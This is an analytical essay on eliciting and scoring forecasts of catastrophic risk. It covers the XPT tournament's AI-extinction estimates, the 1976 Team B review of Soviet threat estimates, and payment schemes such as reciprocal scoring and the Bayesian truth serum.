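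A spread measured in percentage points can depend on one person's answer. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, but FRI reported a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an FRI analyst called that figure a little misleading and said the highest first-stage answer had been 21.9%. One answer of 21.9% among 88 produces a standard deviation of about 2.3 points even if everyone else answers zero. If that forecaster alone moved close to the median, the panel would appear to converge sharply.

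### Movement within the tournament

In the XPT, both groups lowered their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, the AI experts by 0.73 in log-odds and the superforecasters by 0.28. If each side had persuaded the other, the superforecasters' median would have risen. Karger thinks the experts may have responded to arguments, or to news that more people were working on AI safety. If something outside the debate lowered everyone's estimates by 0.28, only 0.45 of the experts' fall is left to explain.

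The tournament had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same months without meeting the other side, so its results can't show whether forecasters changed their estimates because of the other side's arguments or because of news. Organizers could have created such a group by leaving a random half of the teams unmerged. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis supervised by Tetlock, made a similar comparison between forecasters who saw views like their own and forecasters who saw a wider range.

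Karger says the groups also came closer on extinction from AI by 2050 and, to some extent, on extinction from all causes. But he calls persuasion in the tournament "largely a wash", with very little convergence on the short-run questions. The drop from 6% to 3% is statistically significant only if the forecasts are assumed to be independent, and they are not, because the forecasters had been arguing with one another.

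FRI asked about extinction from pathogens only once, after the tournament, so any change in forecasters' estimates of biological risks can't be measured. On nuclear war, forecasters still disagreed widely after the discussion, by two log-odds units, but this final gap doesn't show whether they had disagreed more before it.

Two features of the panel could distort the measured movement in opposite directions. The final medians for extinction from AI cover 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, almost everyone who started in those groups, even though half of all the experts dropped out. FRI therefore presumably kept the last forecasts of people who had left, which could no longer change. Karger also recalls that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. People that certain would probably have moved less than those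 who joined.

Medians don't show how many people changed their estimates or in which direction, since a median can stay the same while half the panel raises its estimates and the other half lowers them. FRI has released the individual forecasts, so anyone could count how many people changed their estimates at each stage and check whether those who wrote the most comments changed theirs the most. A correlation would still be hard to interpret, because people who enjoy changing their minds may also enjoy arguing.

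### Why the disagreement lasted

More effort does not seem to have produced more agreement between forecasters. Some evidence from the XPT does suggest that lack of effort limited convergence. Teams had no minimum level of forum activity once experts and superforecasters were brought together, and one participant said people were tiring by then after months of work. Karger also points out that participants did not have to join calls and that nobody guided teams toward the source of a disagreement. The 2023 study corrected most of these problems, but the gap narrowed by 0.47 log-odds units, compared with 0.45 in the XPT. The two studies recruited different people, so the similarity is partly luck. Within the 2023 study, however, the median skeptic worked more than twice as many hours as the median concerned participant and moved less.

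Different priors would explain why most of the gap remained in both studies. They would also explain a contrast that Karger noticed while reading the debates. Participants often updated when someone pointed out a key fact they had overlooked, as one would expect from the theorems, but not when they were given only another person's conclusion. For example, when an expert justified a forecast by citing Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion went nowhere.

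A weakness of this explanation is that "different priors" can describe any disagreement that survives discussion. It can be tested only by measuring the priors separately, for example by asking participants how fragile civilization is, or how often dramatic predictions come true, before they hear any arguments about a particular risk. The explanation also doesn't make the disagreement reasonable. A forecaster who realizes that she would have started elsewhere with a different temperament has some reason to move toward the other side, even if she has heard no new facts.

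FRI's preferred explanation for the 2023 result was that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. Some of the XPT teams' arguments, as Hadshar lists them, fit this explanation. One side argued that an AI system could improve itself repeatedly and would need to succeed only once, while the other pointed to the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI and the difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places. If trust in theory is the cause, disagreement should grow as questions move further beyond historical experience, as it did for nuclear war. The nuclear specialists and superforecasters were 0.7 log-odds units apart on whether a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but two units apart on whether one would cause extinction. Disagreement would also grow if the specialists knew more about what follows a nuclear war, so this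 pattern supports FRI's explanation without confirming it.

Loyalty to peers probably also played a part. In the second stage of the XPT, participants worked in teams drawn only from their own group, and one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. In the 2023 study, both camps expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If loyalty mattered, the forecasts within each group should have moved closer together in the second stage, then stopped moving when the two groups met. The released forecasts could show whether this happened. A future tournament could put a random half of its participants in mixed teams from the start, before they form loyalties to a side.

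In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that people look for confirmation when no outcome is likely to prove them wrong soon, and they use this to explain both the deadlock and the extreme long-run forecasts of the people most worried about AI. They also cite the finding that the most worried participants overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, which fits this explanation because people who look for agreement tend to find it. But members of a risk-focused community spend much of their time with other worried people, so they would overestimate how common their worry is even if they weighed every argument fairly.

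Karger reports very little convergence on short-run questions and the clearest convergence on extinction from AI by 2050 and 2100, where forecasters had no prospect of being proved wrong soon. This fits poorly with the idea that the prospect of being proved wrong keeps people open-minded, which predicts more convergence on short-run questions. The comparison isn't clean, because participants already agreed more about near-term AI developments at the start and so had less room to converge. An experiment could give the same argument to two randomly assigned groups, ask one about the next two years and the other about the next fifty, and compare how much their forecasts change.

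### Agreement without accuracy

If the two sides had converged, their shared estimate would not necessarily have been more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in 2011. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and had them answer each question five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw the average of other people's answers or the full list, while others saw nothing. Among the students who saw other people's answers, the estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group's collective error did not shrink.

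The arithmetic explains why this is dangerous. For any set of estimates,

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates.

If forecasters copy one another, the variance of their forecasts falls. When the average forecast does not change, the average squared error of the individual forecasts falls by as much as the variance, so the typical forecaster gets closer to the truth even though the group has learned nothing.

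Suppose a panel's estimates center on 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and the true probability is 0.1%. The truth then lies about 1.5 standard deviations below the center, within the range of opinions on the panel. If discussion halves the spread without moving the center, the truth is 3.1 standard deviations away, and a reader who treats the spread as a measure of the panel's uncertainty would almost rule out the true probability.

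For catastrophe estimates, persistent disagreement can therefore be more useful than a compromise. A reader who sees separate estimates of 3% and 0.38% knows that the answer depends on who was asked. If the forecasters had been merged into one panel and agreed on 1%, a reader who saw only that figure would not know this.

### Discussion with feedback

Discussion has a better record on short-run questions. The Good Judgment Project assigned forecasters at random to work in teams or alone, and the teams were more accurate. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. That margin also reflects training and statistical weighting, so discussion accounts for only part of it.

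These teams differed from Lorenz's students in two ways. They could look things up, so members could share useful facts. They also learned within months whether they had been right. A team that argued over whether a president would lose power by June knew by then whose argument had been sound, and a team that merely copied its most confident member would score worse for it. Most of the XPT's questions, by contrast, still had no answer more than two years after the tournament ended.

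A catastrophe tournament could provide some of this feedback in advance. Mixed teams of experts and superforecasters could spend their first two months on questions from the same fields that resolve within weeks, such as the result of the next AI benchmark, the spread of a current outbreak or the outcome of a round of arms talks. They would see everyone's scores before forecasting extinction risk. A random half of the teams would skip this stage. If the teams with feedback converged more on the long-run risks, mistrust of the other side's judgment would explain part of the continued disagreement. Good scores on short-term questions would still not prove anyone right about 2100.

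## Team B and competing analyses of the Soviet threat

In competitive analysis, two teams receive the same evidence, work separately and present rival estimates to a judge. Unlike the two sides of an adversarial collaboration, they don't have to agree on a test. The method is meant to challenge assumptions that everyone in an institution shares and so seldom notices. Both teams see the same files, so differences between their estimates can't come from unequal access to secrets, but they can come from what the members already believed. In the best-known trial of the method, a 1976 US study of Soviet nuclear forces, the organizers chose one team's members for their beliefs.

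### The charge against the official estimates

Each year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services prepared a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet forces for a nuclear war with the United States. Critics charged that these estimates had understated the Soviet buildup for a decade. The 1964 edition stated that there was no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted as many intercontinental missiles as the United States had. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop's separate views in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), as the Soviet force approached the American number, the estimates said that it was unlikely to go much higher. After it did, he wrote, they said that Moscow would not try for decisive superiority.

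The estimates did understate Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s, but they had also overstated the threat. The "missile gap" that worried Washington around 1960 did not exist, and later editions predicted new medium-range missiles that arrived late or never appeared in large numbers. The *Preface* to the declassified papers, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reports that by November 1974 the estimate already described Soviet leaders as probably wanting at least equality, and some advantage if they could get it.

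The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of scientists, executives and former officials, took the complaint to President Gerald Ford in August 1975. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records that John Foster, a physicist on the board, thought the current estimate might be right but overstated a single point of view based on very few facts. He wanted two independent teams to work on important questions, and analysts to build the best case both for and against a decision. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, agreed that the agencies blurred their disputes but warned that if officials always asked for two views, the views would become stylized.

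William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the proposal with the support of every agency chief, and the board agreed to study the next estimate first. The board found weaknesses in that estimate too and repeated its proposal in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. On May 26 Bush approved a draft of the rules by writing "let her fly!! OK" on a note from an aide.

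### Twelve rules and three panels

Leo Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* set out twelve rules for the experiment. The agencies' own analysts, the A Team, would write the estimate as usual. On each of three issues, a separate B Team would study the same information and finish its draft at the same time. The teams would then exchange drafts and meet to defend them, without trying to compromise. Each could revise its draft and comment in writing on the other's. A board of agency heads would discuss everything, Bush would issue the official estimate, and selected readers would receive the B Teams' papers with it. Finally, a panel of senior officials who used such estimates would review the experiment.

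The rules required B Team members to be experts with security clearances who took no part in writing the estimate. They did not mention the members' opinions. But the B Team on Soviet objectives wrote in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), that the organizers had deliberately selected analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". David Binder's *New York Times* story, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Handwriting, 1/3/1977 (2)* (1977), also described pessimism as a condition of selection.

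The assignment was slanted in the same direction. It was to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than estimated, and if so, why the estimates had failed. Nobody asked whether Soviet aims might be less ambitious, so the exercise included only half of Foster's idea of a case for and a case against.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led this panel, the one people usually mean by "Team B". His four colleagues included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. The five advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the US arms control agency. They had twelve weeks to read the files and write a report, and they admitted this was too little time.

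Pipes's panel added weight to a hawkish view that the estimating process already included. Senator Gary Hart noted that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department did, and George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, had been contesting the estimates from inside for 22 years. But as Wallop pointed out, the estimates had long confined such dissents to footnotes.

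### Missile accuracy and air defense

The other two panels dealt with the accuracy of Soviet missiles and with Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers. The Navy blocked a proposed study of anti-submarine warfare on security grounds.

On accuracy the teams did not agree. According to Binder's story, the outsiders thought that Soviet missiles might land within a fifteenth of a nautical mile of their targets, while the CIA's analysts thought a quarter of a mile was closer and saw no hard evidence for the lower figure. The difference mattered because the United States kept its own missiles in hardened silos. Suppose that these figures are the distance *c* within which half the warheads land, and that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance *r*. A standard formula for the chance that one warhead succeeds is

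1 − 0.5^((r/c)²).

If *r* is 0.2 nautical miles (an invented figure), the chance is 36% on the CIA's estimate and 99.8% on the outsiders'. Whether American silos could survive an attack depended almost entirely on missile accuracy. In 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, which suggests that overestimating accuracy had become the greater danger.

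On air defense, the two sides influenced each other and agreed that the Soviet Union was investing heavily but could not yet stop low-flying American bombers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the technical panels the most rewarding part of the experiment. It saw real give-and-take in them but little on Soviet objectives. One possible reason is that radar data or test flights can show that someone is wrong about a technical question. Another is that the technical panels may have had a wider mix of members. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no panel of handpicked pessimists worked on a technical question alone and no mixed panel worked on Soviet objectives.

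### Team B's claims and the later record

Pipes's panel went beyond Soviet objectives and wrote ten papers on particular programs, including the anti-submarine work that the Navy had kept out of the experiment.

| Subject | Official estimates | Pipes's panel | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets near Soviet borders | Suited to attacks on the US as well; perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | About 235 in service in 1984 |
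| Finding US missile submarines in the open ocean | Little potential for success within ten years | Success possible, and some systems perhaps already in use | No effective system came to light |
| Limits on military spending | Competition from civilian needs | None from the civilian economy | Purchases of new weapons hardly grew after about 1976 |
| Civil defense | Could not prevent massive casualties | No reason to doubt that it could keep casualties acceptable | Never tested |

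The dispute over the Backfire bomber began with its range. Most agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refueling, while a recent CIA study estimated about 1,850 to 2,100. The panel replied that the unrefueled range mattered little because every Backfire seen so far could refuel in the air. It conceded that the evidence also supported a regional role, since the Soviet Union had few tankers, rarely practiced refueling and flew the bomber on fairly short missions. The panel projected that the fleet would grow from just over 20 aircraft in 1976 to 500 by early 1984. That would have required building nearly 70 a year, but judging by the number actually in service, the Soviets built about 30.

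On submarines, the panel found it hard to understand why such a large research effort had produced no visible system, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one unnoticed. This reasoning is faulty. Finding no system is at least as likely if the research had failed as if it had succeeded in secret, since analysts might have picked up a trace of a working system. The lack of evidence therefore can't make success more probable. The panel had a stronger case when it objected to a confident ten-year forecast about research that American analysts admitted they understood poorly.

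The panel's strongest evidence seemed to be Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the CIA revised its numbers. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told Ford in May 1976 that the United States had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency. He said the correction made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces, because the same tanks and missiles had cost more than analysts thought. If so, the military was a heavier burden on the economy, and economic limits were more likely to matter. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet purchases of new weapons had been nearly flat since 1976.

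Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian quoted in the online article *Team B*, judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong. He had a stake in the question because he had helped write National Intelligence Estimates in the late 1950s, but the bomber and spending figures support his judgment.

The official estimates were also wrong. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. The estimates had been too low in the 1960s and were already becoming too high when the board chose a panel to push them higher. Pipes's panel can't have caused all of that error, because the review covers forecasts made before the panel met.

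### The argument over Soviet doctrine

Defenders of the panel, including Pipes in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), give more weight to its analysis of Soviet thinking than to its weapons counts. The panel's central complaint was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent reasons as one does. American officials mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a means to prevent it. The panel argued that the estimates attributed the same view to Moscow without evidence, while Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as winnable. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and finds some of the same errors in current US assessments.

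This defense is partly right. The panel was right to insist that analysts read Soviet doctrine and openly state their assumptions about Soviet aims. Even the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which criticized the panel, found the official discussion of objectives too brief to be useful. Wallop added that the 1976 estimate mentioned the Soviet interest in being able to win wars but still measured both sides' forces by their ability to destroy each other's society.

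But the panel inferred what leaders believed from what officers planned. It wrote that the leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won". Military staffs have to plan for wars that their governments expect to be disastrous, so such plans are weak evidence of confidence in victory. For *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials, who described serious preparations to fight a nuclear war and political leaders who feared one and wanted to avoid it. Memories recorded after a country's collapse can be self-serving, but these fit both the doctrine the panel quoted and the caution the CIA saw.

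The panel also treated civil defense as an unmistakable clue to Soviet intentions. It estimated the annual cost at about $1 billion, or roughly four dollars per Soviet citizen. That would pay for shelters for leaders and key workers, which the panel had good evidence of, but it is a small sum for a government that expects to protect its whole society in a nuclear war.

### The 1976 estimate and the leaks

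Officials told Binder that the new estimate, finished in December 1976, was the most somber in more than a decade and that the agencies had redrafted it three times. One military officer said a majority now believed the Soviet Union sought superiority. The outsiders claimed much of the credit, and Keegan reportedly thought the CIA's analysts had completely reversed their view. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected that description.

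It is hard to tell how much the outsiders changed the estimate, because the evidence had changed too. Bush attributed the shift both to information from the past year and to new interpretations of older information. The agencies had revised their spending figures in May, three months before Pipes's panel first met. Historians could get a better answer from the drafts, because the rules required the A Team to finish a draft before reading the B Teams' papers. The confrontation could have caused, at most, the changes the agencies made between that draft and the final text.

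The debaters' status may have counted as much as their arguments. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate outsiders, one of whom told Binder, "Sometimes we left them speechless." An anonymous written exchange, as in a Delphi study, would have tested the arguments with less influence from reputation.

Bush and Cherne had both ordered secrecy, but the press obtained accounts of the dispute that the Senate committee called garbled and one-sided. The committee could not establish who had leaked them. Hart thought the whole exercise was a political effort to force a bleaker estimate, and that the leaks then helped to justify new weapons. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who defended the panel, observed in 1978 that its view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". The panel therefore influenced public debate well before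 anyone could check its forecasts. Binder's story told readers that the organizers had required pessimism, but that requirement is easily forgotten when people repeat only the conclusion.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

Rumsfeld led a second challenge to an official estimate in 1998, as chairman of a commission that Congress had created to assess the missile threat to the United States. The official estimate, issued in 1995, was that no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous United States within fifteen years. The commission's nine members unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to. A few weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and many people took this as proof that the commission was right.

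By 2010, when the fifteen years ended, neither country had successfully tested such a missile. North Korea first did so in 2017. The official forecast was therefore correct, while the commission's can't be scored without knowing when each government made its decision. A forecast of what a country *could* do is useful as a warning, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

Republican leaders in Congress chose six of the nine members of Rumsfeld's commission, and Wolfowitz served again. But the commission also included the physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime critic of missile defense, so its unanimity is better evidence than agreement within Pipes's panel was. The commission may also have seen more than the analysts it criticized, and if an outside team can read every agency's files and the inside team can't, the two no longer have the same evidence. The WMD Commission, which later investigated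 the mistaken estimates of Iraqi weapons, listed a side letter to Rumsfeld's report among many earlier warnings that agencies did not share information.

### A team on each side

Moynihan argued that choosing dissenters was reasonable because the purpose was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong. In 1962, he said, the right panel would have consisted of people who doubted the missile gap. This is a good defense of using the panel to find flaws in the estimates, but not of treating its own conclusions as an independent estimate of the Soviet threat.

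Treating such a panel's conclusion as an estimate adds a second selected sample to the first. In the invented field used earlier, a judge who gave equal weight to the field and to a team from its most worried 16% would raise their estimate from 1% to about 3%, only because of how the organizers picked the team. Adding a third team from the least worried 16%, whose estimate is about 0.1%, would bring the average back to 1% and, more usefully, let the judge hear the best objections from both directions.

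The Senate committee recommended outside panels with a broad range of opinion. Such panels would prevent a one-sided result, but they may settle on the kind of cautious compromise that the board had complained about. Two opposed teams, one on each side of the official estimate, would keep the sharpness that Moynihan wanted, but they would need a judge with no stake in the answer. In 1976 the board that considered the estimates too soft also proposed the experiment, helped choose the B Teams and heard the final presentations.

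Each team should also state probabilities for events that others can check. Pipes's panel came closest when it forecast "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers, but it gave no probability. Suppose it had given an 80% chance that more than 350 would be in service by January 1984, and the A Team had given 30%. There were not that many, so their Brier penalties would have been 0.64 and 0.09. One such question proves little, but several dozen about missiles, submarines and budgets would have let Congress judge the teams by their accuracy instead of their reputations by the mid-1980s. Claims about what Soviet leaders believed could not have been checked until people could read the archives and interview officials.

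Finally, the organizers could have asked every member for an estimate before and after they read the secret files. If Pipes's panel had started at an 80% chance that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war and ended at 82%, its conclusion would have come almost entirely from its members' earlier beliefs. A team of skeptics moving from 20% to 50% after reading the same files would have been a much better reason to worry.

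## Rewarding forecasts on questions that never resolve

Analysts could eventually count the bombers that Team B had forecast, but no one would be left after human extinction to apply a proper scoring rule. Even if a disaster leaves survivors, a prize for accurate forecasts may come too late to motivate anyone. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 payable in 2100 is worth less than $3 today.

When a question never resolves, forecasters lose no points by reporting what their group expects instead of what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *p* but reports *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to their expected penalty. A forecaster who privately believes 1% but reports the 9% that colleagues expect therefore loses 0.0064 on average if the question resolves. If it never resolves, the forecaster loses nothing and still gets the colleagues' approval immediately. The same applies to a forecaster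 who believes 9% but reports 1% to please skeptical colleagues.

Several payment schemes score forecasters against other people's answers instead of the missing outcome. They reward intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts other people's forecasts.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the version that catastrophe researchers have used most. Organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and randomly assign them to two teams. Members of each team study a question together, and each then predicts the other team's median forecast. Once everyone has answered, the organizers pay forecasters more the closer their predictions came to that median. Forecasters can learn within days how well they did on a question about 2100.

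Reciprocal scoring resembles a contest the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined in 1936, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes it as output agreement between groups. Output agreement schemes pay people when their answers match. Reciprocal scoring differs by using forecasters with good records, who presumably expect one another to aim for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

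### When honest effort pays

Forecasters can also match one another's answers without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

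Now suppose everyone knows that Anna will do the serious modeling, and believes that serious modeling leads everyone to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too, so the only remaining equilibrium is for all three to forecast 500 million. Karger and colleagues say that this argument extends to any number of forecasters.

One diligent forecaster is enough to make honest effort the best strategy for everyone only if all forecasters have to match one another. In the version recommended for real tournaments, the prize depends on the other team's median. If 24 members of a 25-person team answer 0, the median is 0 whatever the one diligent member answers, so their opponents' best prediction is also 0. Honest effort is then the best strategy only for forecasters who expect most of the other team to make it too.

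The formal model in the paper avoids this problem by assuming that every forecaster cares at least a little about the truth. Each tries to minimize

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *m*)² + C(*e*),

where *f* is the forecast, θ is the truth, *m* is the average of the others' forecasts, and C(*e*) is the cost of effort *e*. The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. Suppose π is nine times α, her research points to 500 million, and she expects everyone else to answer 0. Her best answer is 50 million. But if the others reason the same way, she should expect 50 million from them and answer 95 million, and repeating the argument takes everyone to 500 million.

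This result depends on two assumptions that often fail in catastrophe forecasting. The first is that forecasters' evidence is scattered around the truth with no shared bias, which rules out estimator selection. The second is that forecasters have no information in common, but many of them have read the same few published estimates. Suppose a published estimate and a forecaster's own research are equally reliable, so that an honest forecaster would give each a weight of one half. In equilibrium, she gives her own research a weight of only α/(2α + π). That is 1/11, or about 9%, if π is nine times α, and zero if she cares only about the prize. Karger and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, who showed that paying people to match each other's answers elicits what is common knowledge among them.

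Karger and colleagues discuss four other ways in which the method can fail:

- **Expected bias.** A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased will imitate the bias. In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues give the example of a team that believes its opponents are obsessed with biological war and simply copies the obsession. Their remedy is to use superforecasters, whose records make such suspicions less plausible.
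- **Private information.** Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language gains nothing by using it if the other team has not seen it. With 50 people on the other team, each with a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
- **Laziness.** Organizers can require regular contributions to the discussion and award separate prizes for well-argued explanations.
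- **Collusion.** Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Organizers can hide who is on which team, use more than two teams, or compare each forecast with those of randomly chosen people.

The remedy for private information doesn't work for secrets. If each member of the other team has only a 0.1% chance of learning about an unreported laboratory accident or a false alarm at a missile base, there is a 95% chance that none of them will. A biologist or officer who knows about such an event then has a financial reason to leave it out of her forecast.

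None of these remedies corrects a bias that both teams share. Random assignment even makes such a bias harder to notice, because it gives the two teams nearly the same mix of people. If the organizers recruited everyone from a community whose members typically estimate 9%, each team would correctly predict that the other would estimate about 9%, and would collect its prizes.

### A test on short-run questions

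Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,479 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York and India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers excluded participants who failed comprehension checks, rushed the survey or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 for the analysis.

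The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers chose the winners at random. The superforecasters on the panel also competed on accuracy. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so a more negative number means a smaller error.

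| Basis for the prizes | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error across five forecasts from low to high | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring by outcomes (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery. On the secondary measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes (p = 0.03). The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

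The experiment shows that people will put effort into forecasts even when no outcome is expected, but it doesn't show that they will work out for themselves that honesty is the best strategy. The researchers told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate and that "the best way to maximize your chances of winning" was to be as accurate as possible. The control group received neither message, and its members might also have done better if the researchers had asked them to be accurate.

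Participants do not seem to have thought much about the superforecasters. The reciprocal group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 of the group scored on outcomes and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. Most of them probably just gave their own best guess, which is what tournament organizers want. But that was easy here because nobody had a reputation or a cause at stake in questions like the temperature in Sydney. A harder test would use short-run questions on which two camps openly disagree, and would tell participants which camp's median to predict.

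### Forecasts of pandemic policies

Reciprocal scoring can also reward forecasts about policies that nobody will carry out. Ordinary conditional questions are a poor way to estimate the effects of such policies. If forecasters estimate deaths with and without a mask mandate, they may give a higher number with the mandate because governments are more likely to impose one in a severe epidemic. Karger and colleagues therefore ask for a baseline forecast and a second forecast that assumes the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. The difference between the two forecasts is the policy's estimated effect.

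A test of this method in the summer of 2020 used two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 11 separate policies and two combinations. They worked alone for the first four days, then discussed their forecasts with their own team. The two teams had no contact with each other, but they ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

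The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. For 2020, the combined median was about 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the median probability of more than 300,000 deaths was only 5%, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement on policies therefore gives little reassurance, because people with similar backgrounds who read the same epidemiological models can make the same mistakes. Later studies supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

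Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about how they had played. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they had sometimes departed from it, by about 15% on average. Seven participants said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively wrong, and four had suspected the other team of a bias. Seven of the 19 misreported their beliefs even though they had been chosen for their seriousness and the question did not divide them into camps, so misreporting may be more common on more contested subjects.

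### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme that can reward unpopular opinions in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents pick one of several answers and predict what share of the others will pick each one. Someone who chose answer *k* receives

ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *w* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *x* is the share of respondents who chose an answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y* is this respondent's own prediction. The sum runs over all the answers, and *w* is a positive weight that the organizers choose.

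The first term, the information score, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. If 10% of respondents choose an answer that the group expected 4% to choose, that answer scores ln(0.10/0.04), or about 0.92. An answer that 90% choose when the group expected 96% scores ln(0.90/0.96), or about −0.06. The second term rewards accurate predictions of how many respondents choose each answer. It is zero for someone who correctly predicted 10% and 90%, and about −0.03 times *w* for someone who predicted 4% and 96%.

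The method works because people can infer from their own opinion something about how common it is. Someone who thinks a nuclear war is likely has probably seen evidence that others have seen too, so she should expect more agreement than a skeptic would predict. She therefore expects others, on average, to underestimate how many people share her opinion, so her honest answer has the highest expected information score. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if the group is large and its members share a prior about how opinions are distributed.

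Experiments suggest that the scheme makes people more candid. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own questionable research practices, and promised some of them larger charity donations for answers that the scheme scored as truthful. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Morgan Frank and colleagues that found the scheme improved honesty in online surveys.

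More honest answers would help in catastrophe surveys, where people may hide estimates that could embarrass them, as the disease specialists in David Manheim's 2018 study feared. But a sincere answer can still be wrong, and an answer can also seem surprisingly common, and so score well, because the people who gave it are overrepresented in the sample. Suppose 5% of a field thinks extinction is likely, and everyone in the field knows this and predicts 5%. If these people are four times as likely as their colleagues to answer the survey, they will make up about 17% of respondents. Their information score will be ln(0.174/0.05), or about 1.25, only because they responded at a higher rate.

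### Surprisingly popular answers

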